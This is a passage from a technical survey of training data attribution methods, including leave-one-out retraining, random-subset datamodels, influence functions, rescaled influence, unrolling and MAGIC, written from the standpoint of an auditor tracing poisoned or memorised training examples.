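Whether training is predictable at a fixed seed depends partly on the learner. Ilyas and Engstrom require the learner to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the measurement. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, but developers can often modify them to meet it. For smooth learners, the MAGIC algorithm predicts almost exactly how removing a random 1% of the data affects a single model. Removing examples by setting their weights to zero also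 helps because it keeps every other example in its original batch.

An auditor who wants to know why a deployed model misbehaves needs the single-model effect, because users interact with that model, not an average over seeds. This effect doesn't show whether the same example would cause misbehaviour in the next training run, or whether another example would have taken its place. The auditor also has to choose how to remove the example, since "this model without the example" means something different for each option in the table.

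A developer who plans to delete suspicious data and retrain needs the distributional answer, because the new model will usually have a new seed. So does anyone assessing how dangerous a data source is before training. The distribution shows how often an example leads to a bad model, but not whether a particular deployed model is bad. Testing that model can reveal bad behaviour without showing whether the example caused it.

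In practice, an auditor's access may determine which effect they can measure. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between access to the training algorithm, to the intermediate parameters, and to the final model only. Replaying a run exactly requires the data, the training code, the initial weights, the data order and hardware that gives repeatable results. An outside auditor who has only the final model therefore cannot measure a single-model effect by retraining.

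### An example's influence changes during training

The leave-one-out effect also depends on when in training the auditor measures it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species such as dogs and cats. The researchers retrained the network without one of the eight and compared the losses on the others throughout training.

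While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about sparrows, because dogs and sparrows share animal features. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. The effect changed sign even though the training data stayed the same.

In another experiment, they removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 passes over the data, starting at different times. Removing the dog raised the loss on the cat most around pass 3,000 and lowered it most around pass 6,000. They measured the loss during each removal, so the experiment shows when the network was sensitive to the dog example, but not how much of the effect lasted until the end of training.

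Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. At first, training on opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed. Here they estimated influence without retraining, from how the losses on different tokens varied together under small random changes to the model's weights.

They did use retraining to study how a 3-million-parameter language model learns to continue repeated patterns. For example, if "A B" appears early in a text, the model learns to predict B when A appears again. In each run, they multiplied the weight of such patterns by four during a different window of 500 steps. In the unmodified run, the parts of the network that perform this task formed around step 7,000. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form earlier, in some cases by step 5,000. Extra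 weight near the start of training delayed them or prevented stable learning.

All these runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the differences between them must come from the extra weight and its timing. But each window had only one run, so other seeds might give different results.

The changes in sign also matter for methods that add up an example's contributions over all of training. Lee and colleagues warn that contributions from different stages can cancel, which hides the role the example played during training. An auditor interested only in the final model needs just the net effect. If the developer releases an earlier checkpoint, however, the auditor has to measure the effects again for that checkpoint.

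In larger models, an example's position in the data order affects how much of its influence survives. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each batch influenced the final validation loss of Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. Influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually late in training. These are averages over ordinary text, so a planted example may not follow the same pattern.

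Later data can also weaken the effect of an earlier example. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an early text about quantum computing loses more of its influence if many similar texts follow than if few do. The later texts mask the early one, much as an exact copy masks an example under the nearest-neighbour rule. Two identical copies of a planted text can therefore have different effects if the learner processes them at different times, but an influence function computed only from the final model gives them the same score.

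## What can models trained on random subsets reveal?

An auditor can leave out many examples at once by tossing a coin for each example to decide whether to include it, training a model on the resulting subset, and repeating this a few thousand times. An example's score is the average measurement over the models that trained on it, minus the average over those that didn't. Every model contributes to every score, so this takes much less compute than retraining without one example at a time. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this approach downsampling.

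### Coin tosses as the random inputs

We fix the dataset, which may be poisoned. The inclusion bit $b_i$ is 1 if the subset contains example $i$, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. The auditor draws all $n$ bits and the seed independently, so the measurement $Z$ is a function of $n+1$ independent inputs. The Efron–Stein inequality therefore holds for any learner and any data, provided $Z$ has finite variance.

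Duplicates, mixed sources and planted examples are a problem for the jackknife because it treats the data as random. Here the randomness comes only from the auditor's coin flips and seeds, which an attacker who planted examples beforehand can't affect. But the variance then describes only how much the measurement varies between models trained on random subsets of this dataset, not how much it would vary if the developer collected a new one.

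Let $D_i$ be the leave-one-out effect of example $i$ when the training set is that example plus the rest of the subset. This effect depends on which other examples are present. Let $m_i$ be its average over the other bits, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance across seeds for a given subset. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p(1-p)\,m_i^2 \;\le\; \operatorname{Var}(Z) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^n p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[D_i^2] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2].$$

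The upper bound is the Efron–Stein inequality. With the other bits fixed, the seed-averaged measurement takes one of two values that differ by $D_i$, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Its variance is then $p(1-p)D_i^2$, and averaging this over the other bits gives example $i$'s term in the sum. Seed noise adds the last term.

The lower bound comes from splitting the measurement into uncorrelated pieces, as in the proof of the inequality. The piece for bit $i$ alone is $m_i(b_i - p)$, with variance $p(1-p)m_i^2$. The total variance is at least the sum of these $n$ single-bit variances. The lower bound omits interactions between examples, and the upper bound overcounts them.

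By the lower bound, a small variance limits how large the examples' average effects can be. Suppose $p = ½$ and the variance of $Z$ at some query is 0.01. The squares of the $m_i$ then add up to at most 0.04, so no example has an average effect above 0.2 and at most four have an effect of 0.1 or more. If $Z$ is a probability, its variance can't exceed 0.25, so the squares add up to at most 1. The counting bound for bagging follows from this, because removing an example changes the average prediction over random half-size subsets by $m_i/2$.

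However, $m_i$ measures the example's effect in subsets of about $pn$ examples. It approaches the leave-one-out effect in the full dataset only as $p$ approaches 1, and the two can differ greatly for smaller $p$.

### Scores from a covariance

The auditor can calculate $m_i$ from the covariance between the inclusion bit and the measurement:

$$m_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b_i, Z)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The covariance of $b_i$ and $Z$ is the average of $(b_i - p)Z$, where $b_i - p$ equals $1-p$ with probability $p$ and $-p$ with probability $1-p$. The covariance is therefore $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average measurement with example $i$ and the average without it. The other bits have the same distribution in both groups, so this difference is $m_i$. A randomised medical trial estimates the average effect of a treatment from the same kind of difference.

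If $Z$ is 1 when the model predicts a label correctly and 0 otherwise, $m_i$ is a version of cross-influence averaged over random subsets. When the query is example $i$ itself, $m_i$ is a version of the memorisation score.

The same numbers appear as the weights of a *datamodel*, a formula that predicts the measurement from the inclusion bits. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used a linear formula, which is a constant plus a weight for each example in the subset. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that when the bits are independent, the weights that minimise mean squared error are exactly the $m_i$.

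Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, and another 2.85 million on subsets of 10%, 20% and 75%. They measured the *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The correlation between the predicted margins and the average margins of models trained on new subsets was above 0.99. This figure pools all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others, but the relation was also close to linear for individual images.

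Deleting chosen images from the full training set is a harder test, because the datamodels learned only from random subsets. The predicted effect of a deletion is the sum of the deleted images' weights. Ilyas and colleagues deleted between 10 and 1,280 images at a time and found a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual effects. On a dataset of satellite photographs, the correlation was 0.90.

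They also used the largest weights to look for small sets of training images that a prediction depends on. For a fifth of the test images they tried, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images would make retrained models misclassify the image on average. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of all their estimated sets. An auditor who removed the images in such a set one at a time might not have detected any effect.

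### Two copies of the same example

Suppose the dataset contains two copies of an example, and the model gives a certain answer if it trains on at least one of them. Let $Z$ be 1 if the model gives this answer and 0 otherwise. Removing either copy from the full dataset leaves the other, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. With $p = 1/2$, a random subset is equally likely to contain both copies, only the first, only the second, or neither.

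| Copies in the subset | $Z$ | Effect of the first copy, $D_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

Each copy matters whenever the other is missing, so $m_1 = m_2 = ½$. Training on random subsets therefore reveals an effect that leave-one-out retraining misses completely.

All three parts of the two-sided bound are easy to calculate:

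- The lower bound is $2 \times ¼ \times (½)^2 = 0.125$.
- $Z$ is 1 with probability ¾, so its variance is $¾ \times ¼ = 0.1875$.
- $D_1^2$ is 1 half the time, so the upper bound is $2 \times ¼ \times ½ = 0.25$.

The interaction between the copies has a variance of 0.0625. The lower bound omits it and the upper bound counts it twice, so the average of the two bounds is exact. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) points out the same pattern in two variance estimates for bagged predictors. One estimate omits interactions and the other counts pairwise interactions twice, so their average is too high only if three or more examples interact.

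### Choosing the inclusion probability

If any one of $k$ copies is enough, a copy matters only when all the others are missing, so its average effect is $m_i = (1-p)^{k-1}$. With ten copies, this is 0.002 at $p = ½$ and 0.63 at $p = 0.05$.

A low $p$ also makes the score noisier, because few models then contain any given copy. If most of the variation in $Z$ comes from other sources and doesn't depend on $p$, the standard error of the score is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The score is then largest relative to its standard error when $p = 1/(2k)$.

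| Copies, $k$ | Score at $p = ½$ | Best $p$ | Score at the best $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 100 | less than $10^{-29}$ | 0.005 | 0.61 |

With 100 copies in a dataset of 50,000, the best subsets would contain only about 250 examples. Many learning algorithms would learn very little from so few, and the resulting models might never produce the answer.

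Some behaviours also need several copies. If the model needs at least $t$ of the $k$ copies, a copy matters only when exactly $t-1$ of the others are present. If there are 50 copies and the model needs 10, the score is about 0.15 at $p = 0.18$ but less than 0.00001 at $p = 1/2$.

An experiment in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows this kind of masking in a neural network. The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images and measured the score for the attacker's label on a poisoned test image. Randomly removing up to half of the training data did not change this score. The poison's effect became visible only in subsets with between 10% and 50% of the data.

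The auditor usually doesn't know how many copies there are or how many the model needs. Lin and colleagues therefore pick a new value of $p$ for each subset and average the effects with equal weight on each value, which gives what they call the average marginal effect. If $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this average equals the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it.

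Each of $k$ interchangeable copies has a Shapley value of $1/k$, however many of them the model needs. This value is always positive, but for 50 copies it is only 0.02, compared with a score of 0.15 at the best single $p$. However, the Shapley values of the copies sum to 1, which is how much the measurement changes when all of them are removed from the full dataset. Ten copies that each score 0.63 at $p = 0.05$ have a total score of 6.3, although removing all ten also changes the measurement by only 1. Scores at a low $p$ can thus identify the copies without predicting the effect of removing them.

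Ilyas and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in ordinary images. For one test image, the largest weights from 10% subsets identified a group of near-duplicates that 50% subsets missed. For other images the reverse happened. They suggest that small subsets are better for predictions that depend on large groups of examples, and large subsets for predictions that depend on a few. A random tenth of the data rarely includes more than one or two of a handful of crucial images, so their effects are hard to separate from those of everything else that is missing. An auditor looking for both kinds of dependence should therefore use several values of $p$, especially for text collections, where near-duplicates are common.

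### When single-example scores do not add up

Saunshi and colleagues studied the interactions using harmonic analysis, which splits a function of the inclusion bits into the same uncorrelated pieces as before. Each piece is now a number multiplied by a product of rescaled bits. They proved that the mean squared error of the best linear datamodel equals the total variance of the pieces with two or more bits. For the two copies at $p = ½$, the best formula is $0.25 + 0.5b_1 + 0.5b_2$. It is off by 0.25 for every combination of the two bits, so its mean squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance.

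An auditor can estimate this error without finding all $n$ weights. They train one model on a random subset and another on a related subset, which keeps each bit of the first with probability $\rho$ and redraws it otherwise. A piece with $k$ bits contributes to the average product of the two measurements only when the second subset keeps all $k$ bits, so its contribution is proportional to $\rho^k$. The auditor can then repeat this for several values of $\rho$ and fit a polynomial to the averages to separate single-example effects from interactions. The slope of the polynomial at $\rho = 1$ is the upper sum in the two-sided bound, apart from seed noise. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the number of models needed to estimate the error depends on the desired precision, not on the size of the dataset.

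They tried the method on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, with $p = ½$ and ten seeds per subset. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated error of the best linear formula was less than 10% of the average squared margin. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem, because the average squared margin includes the square of the mean. If a margin has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, its average square is 10, so the error is at most 10% of the average square even if all the variation comes from interactions. They also found that linear formulas fit best when models were confidently right or confidently wrong, but dividing by the average square would tend to produce this pattern anyway.

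Interactions matter most when the auditor wants to predict the effect of removing a group. Saunshi and colleagues proved that the average effect of deleting a group from a random subset is $p$ times the sum of its members' scores, plus a correction for interactions within the group. Deleting both copies in our example lowers the average of $Z$ from 0.75 to 0. The scores account for $½ \times (½ + ½) = 0.5$ of this drop, and the correction is the remaining 0.25.

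The correction can grow exponentially with the size of the group. In one case they describe, a model answers correctly only if it has trained on more than half of a set of related examples. If $p$ is well above ½, nearly every subset contains enough of them, so deleting one example almost never changes the answer, but deleting a large part of the set does.

The choice of measurement can reduce the problem. A probability barely changes once it is close to 1, but the margin can keep rising. For a smooth version of the same example, Saunshi and colleagues show that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is exactly linear in the bits, so the effects of single examples add up. This may help explain why linear datamodels predict margins so well. Changing the measurement can't help with the two copies, though, because a model trained on one copy behaves exactly like a model trained on both.

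### The study by Feldman and Zhang

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang used random subsets to test Feldman's theory that learners need to memorise rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet (more than a million photographs) and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Every network received a random 70% of the training data. A larger share would have brought the scores closer to true leave-one-out effects but left fewer networks trained without each example.

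Every subset had the same size, so including one example meant leaving out another, and the inclusion bits were not fully independent. The difference between the two averages therefore measures an example's effect relative to the average effect of the others. For a measurement that counts the training examples, this difference is zero. Fixing the subset size has little effect on memorisation scores, because a typical example barely affects whether the model labels another example correctly. Ilyas and colleagues, who also used subsets of fixed size, proved that for random halves of a large dataset the difference in averages agrees with the least-squares weights up to a constant factor.

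On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.25. Images with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, while those near 0 were typical of their class. Memorisation mattered far less on MNIST, where the images are much more alike.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training images that helped with particular test images. They selected pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which had only one such training image. When the increase in probability was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

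Feldman and Zhang checked the CIFAR-100 result by removing all 964 training images in the pairs and retraining. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, about as much as if they had removed 11,000 random images. Nearly all the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This confirms that the selected images mattered as a group, but it doesn't test each image's score.

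Two runs of the selection on CIFAR-100, each with 2,000 networks, tested its repeatability. They selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other. Pairs close to the threshold of 0.15 caused much of the disagreement, because small errors could move them to either side. The memorisation scores were much more consistent between runs.

To save computation, Feldman and Zhang also trained a network once on all the data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its influence. An auditor who retrains only a small part of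 a large pretrained model faces the same difficulty.

### How many models are enough?

With $B$ models, the standard error of one example's score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{B\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the measurement between models. If the measurement is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $v$ is at most 0.25. In the study by Feldman and Zhang, the standard error was therefore at most about 0.017 with 4,000 networks and 0.024 with 2,000. This is precise enough to recognise a memorisation score of 0.25, but not an effect of 0.01.

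Sharing the models among all the examples greatly reduces the training required. In the earlier calculation, detecting effects of 0.01 took about 160 million separate runs. With random halves, 6,400 models give the same precision, if the choice of subset adds little to the seed noise. The saving shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. At $p = 0.99$ the standard error is five times as large as at $p = ½$, so the auditor would need about 25 times as many models.

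Errors that are small for each score become large in total when the auditor sums the squared scores to estimate the lower sum. As with separate runs, noise inflates each squared score, on average by the square of its standard error. After multiplication by $p(1-p)$, the excess is $v/B$ per example, or $nv/B$ for the whole sum. With 50,000 examples and 2,000 models, the excess is $25v$. The true sum can't exceed $v$, so the raw estimate of this lower bound would be at least 25 times the variance it is supposed to lie below.

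Wager and colleagues met the same problem with bagging. Their variance estimate for a bagged predictor is a sum of squared covariances between each model's prediction and the number of times each example appears in its training sample. They correct it by subtracting

$$\frac{n\hat v}{B},$$

where $\hat v$ is the observed variance between the models' predictions. This requires no extra training, and it also works for learners that use random seeds. For inclusion bits, we divide each squared covariance by $p(1-p)$ and then subtract the same amount.

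They found that without the correction, the number of models often has to grow in proportion to $n^{1.5}$ before the error from using too few models is as small as the error from having limited data. With the correction, it only has to grow in proportion to $n$. Ignoring constants, a dataset of 50,000 examples would need 50,000 models instead of 11 million. An auditor who only wants to compare the lower sum with the total variance needs fewer. With 2,000 models, their formula implies a standard error of about $0.16v$ for the corrected sum, which is enough to tell whether single-example effects explain most of the variance or almost none of it.

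The correction improves the total but doesn't show which of the 50,000 scores are real. Part of the noise in each score comes from which other influential examples are present, and a regression on all the bits together can remove it. Ordinary least squares would need more models than examples, so Lin et al. and Ilyas et al. used the *lasso*, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero.

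If only $k$ examples matter, Lin and colleagues prove that a number of models proportional to $k \log n$ is enough. In their test with 50 poisoned images among 50,000, they used about 12,500 models trained from scratch. On average, 97% of the images their method selected were poisoned, but it found only 54% of the poisoned images. The penalty also helps when there are far more models. Ilyas and colleagues found that a fit to 300,000 models without the penalty predicted the results of training on new subsets less accurately than a fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

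Saunshi and colleagues show that the penalty also distorts the scores, because it moves every weight towards zero and sets the small ones to zero, however many models are trained. An example with a weight of zero may therefore still have an effect. The theorem by Lin and colleagues also assumes that a few examples account for nearly all the influence, which is plausible for a small set of poisons but not for behaviour learned from thousands of ordinary texts.

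To decide which of the remaining weights to trust, Lin and colleagues give every example an extra, fake inclusion bit. They draw it in the same way as the real one but ignore it during training, so any weight it receives is noise. Their method compares each real bit's weight with that of its fake partner. The number of fake bits whose weight exceeds their partner's by a given margin estimates how many real bits would do the same by chance. The auditor can set the margin to keep the expected share of false alarms low. This doesn't help find masked examples, whose weights at a badly chosen $p$ are as small as those of the fake bits.

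All of this requires training thousands of models. Ilyas and colleagues could train a network on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. If a full training run takes a week and the time is proportional to the amount of data, 2,000 runs on random halves would take about 19 years on the same hardware.

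## How can an example's effect be estimated without retraining?

Training on random subsets still takes thousands of runs, too many for a large model. Methods that need less computation start from the influence function, the derivative that Jaeckel used to estimate variances, and extrapolate from the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight to the effect of removing the example. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted this approach to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

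### Deriving the influence function

Suppose the learner chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average training loss, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j L(z_j, \theta)$. The *gradient* $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.

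Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to example $i$, so that the learner minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_i, \theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes the example. The derivation has four steps:

1. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the total slope is zero: $\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_i, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$.
2. For small $\varepsilon$, the new minimum is close to the old one, so $\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + H(\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta)$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$.
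3. Ignoring terms of order $\varepsilon^2$, this gives $\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$.
4. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ and multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

$$\Delta_i \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

The derivation assumes that training converges to the minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that the average loss curves upwards in every direction. The last condition makes the minimum unique and the Hessian invertible.

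An example has a large estimated effect if the model fits it poorly, which makes its gradient large, or if it pushes the parameters in a direction that has little effect on the loss of the other examples. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training points.

A model with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. They find $H^{-1}\nabla m$ by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much work as computing a gradient. After that, estimating the effect of each training example takes only that example's gradient and one dot product.

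Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on one misclassified test image, the estimates closely matched the effects measured by retraining. In another test, they trained a model on about 20,000 patients to predict which would return to hospital. Only four of these patients were children under ten, and three of the four had returned. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the formula estimated that each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

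Influence functions can also be inaccurate when the loss is not smooth. For a support vector machine, whose loss has a corner where the slope jumps, they greatly overestimated the effects of training examples. Rounding off the corner in the influence calculation, without retraining the model, gave estimates with a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects.

### Where the estimate fails on linear regression

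For least squares, we can compare the influence function with Cook's exact formula. In that formula, $v_i$ is the *leverage* of example $i$, usually written $h_i$. It is the weight of the example's own label in its fitted value. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all examples add up to the number of coefficients in the model.

Let $r_i$ be the residual, the label minus the fitted value. Cook's formula gives the example's effect on the prediction at its own input, while the influence function leaves out the denominator:

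$$\text{true effect} = \frac{h_i r_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad \text{influence function} = h_i r_i.$$

The true effect is also the sum of the series $h_i r_i + h_i^2 r_i + h_i^3 r_i + \dots$, and the influence function keeps only the first term. The following table shows the difference for a straight line fitted to the five data points from the first section.

| Example (input, label) | Leverage | Residual | True effect | Influence function |
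|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.44 | −2.45 | −1.95 | −1.09 |
| (2, 6) | 0.34 | +1.41 | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| (4, 5) | 0.22 | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| (7, 8) | 0.26 | +2.73 | +0.96 | +0.71 |
| (11, 4) | 0.75 | −1.82 | −5.32 | −1.36 |

The influence function's estimate is worst for (11, 4), which lies far from the other inputs and pulls the line towards itself. The estimate there is about a quarter of the true effect, compared with about three quarters for (7, 8).

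At a leverage of 0.95, the estimate is 20 times too small. Errors like this can also change how examples rank. Suppose one example has a leverage of 0.95 and a residual of 0.05, and another has a leverage of 0.1 and a residual of 1. Removing the first changes its own prediction by 0.95, and removing the second changes its own by 0.11. The influence function's estimates are 0.05 and 0.10, which reverses the order.

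We expect a memorised example to have high leverage and a small residual, since the model fits its label closely only because that label is in the training set. The influence function is therefore least accurate for the examples that a memorisation audit is meant to find.

### Newton steps and rescaled influence functions

The error arises because the influence function uses the curvature of the loss on all the examples, including the one the auditor wants to remove. A *Newton step* uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples instead. For least squares, this gives the exact effect because the loss is quadratic, so one Newton step reaches its minimum.

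A Newton step requires a new inverse Hessian for every group of examples the auditor considers removing. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) reduce this computation in *Rescaled Influence Functions* by taking a separate Newton step for each example and adding the results. For logistic regression, this amounts to dividing each example's influence function by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is a version of leverage that also depends on the predicted probability.

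The two methods were compared on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, each using a logistic regression on fixed features. Between 0.1% and 5% of the training data was removed. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining in nearly every case, whereas ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects. The two methods agreed when there were far more examples than features, or when a strong penalty kept the coefficients small.

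The result also explains why earlier researchers had often found that influence function estimates were too small but correlated well with the true effects. If all examples have similar leverage, the missing factor is nearly the same for all of them, so leaving it out preserves their ranking. In Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiment classifying cats and dogs, the factor varied enough for influence functions to rank whole groups of removed images incorrectly.

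Rubinstein and Hopkins also tried a simple form of poisoning, in which they gave a test image of a car or truck the wrong label and added it to the training set. They then estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the true effects, and the ordinary ones were usually too small. But the poison was a single image with no copies, which is the easiest kind for a leave-one-out method to detect. They do not expect their method to be a secure general defence.

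Copies are a problem for the rescaled method because it adds up single-example effects. Suppose a least-squares model is trained on two identical examples, each with a leverage of 0.49 and a residual of 0.02. Removing both changes the prediction at their input by 0.98, but the two rescaled effects add up to only 0.04. A Newton step for the pair gives 0.98, but the auditor must already know which two examples to remove. The theorem behind the rescaled method assumes that different examples affect the model in largely separate ways, and copies violate this assumption.

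Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived how the errors grow for logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ normally distributed features, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. When one random example is removed, the average error in the estimated parameters is $d/n^2$ for a Newton step and $d^{1.5}/n^2$ for the influence function, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the influence function's error is therefore about ten times larger. For larger random groups, they recommend also multiplying the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$, where $k$ is the number of examples removed.

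### Approximating the curvature of a network

Neural networks violate the derivation's assumptions. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, there are many minima, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. To handle this, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*, an approximation with no downward curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

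Damping makes the inverse exist, but it also shrinks some estimated effects. Damping of 0.01 makes the estimated response about 100 times smaller in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, but only 1% smaller in one with a curvature of 1. An unusual example often acts in directions where the rest of the data provides little curvature, so damping can hide its effect.

*EK-FAC* makes the calculation practical for large networks. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of $10^{12}$ entries with two of $10^6$ entries each. It then adjusts the strength of the curvature in each direction to fit the data better. Part of the error comes from treating layers separately and using only two matrices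 for each, so more data does not remove it.

### Differentiating through the training run

*Unrolling* follows the effect of one example's weight through every update the learner made, so it does not require training to have reached a minimum. Suppose the learner moves the parameters against the gradient with step size $\eta$. If a step uses example $i$ by itself, a small increase in the example's weight shifts the parameters in proportion to $-\eta \nabla L(z_i)$. Each later step multiplies this shift by $I - \eta H_s$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_s$ is the curvature of the loss at step $s$. The derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example's weight is the sum of the resulting shifts over all steps that used the example.

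The curvature therefore determines how long an effect lasts. If $\eta$ times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, less than 1% of a shift in that direction remains after 500 steps. If the product is 0.0001, about 95% remains.

Unrolling can give a very different answer from the influence function. In the earlier example, a learner processes five labels in order and moves a fraction $1/t$ of the way towards the $t$-th label. Unrolling takes the derivative with respect to the weight of the first label, 2, and gives an effect of +0.4, which is exactly the effect of skipping that label's turn. The influence function of the mean gives −0.6, which approximates the effect of −0.75 from deleting the label and moving each later label up one turn.

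Unrolling needs the intermediate states of the training run, which take up a lot of memory. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case where exact unrolling had been applied to a network with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a few saved checkpoints and can estimate the effect of data used early in training.

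With one segment, their formula is close to an influence function with damping equal to one divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. Damping can thus also represent training that stopped before it converged.

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC computes the derivative exactly using REPLAY, an algorithm that works backwards through the training run and recomputes earlier states as needed. For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY keeps only about $\log T$ states in memory. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses the same kind of derivative to choose training data. The method starts from a random selection and repeatedly changes how many copies of each example to include to lower the loss on a target task.

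MAGIC requires a smooth learner, and making a standard training procedure smooth can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't measure any effect that examples had during those steps.

### What the linear datamodeling score tests

Researchers usually evaluate these methods with the *linear datamodeling score*, which they calculate for each query as follows:

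1. Choose many random subsets of the training data to remove, for example 1% of it each time.
2. Retrain without each subset and record the measurement.
3. Predict each result by adding up the estimated effects of the removed examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in the correct order.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC's average score over queries was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The existing methods they tested scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, which a rank correlation does not measure.

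These scores don't show that MAGIC estimates single-example effects accurately. Removing 1% of CIFAR-10 removes 500 images, and errors for a few of them hardly affect the total. Suppose 49,999 examples have effects of size 0.002, half positive and half negative, and one memorised example has an effect of 0.1. If a method estimated the memorised example's effect at a twentieth of its true size and all the others exactly, its predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with the true changes. Of 300 random subsets, only about three would leave out the memorised example.

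The queries in these tests were also held-out examples, so the scores measure cross-influence, not self-influence. Gunn (2026) adds in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that random removals may not represent important cases, such as removing many closely related examples.

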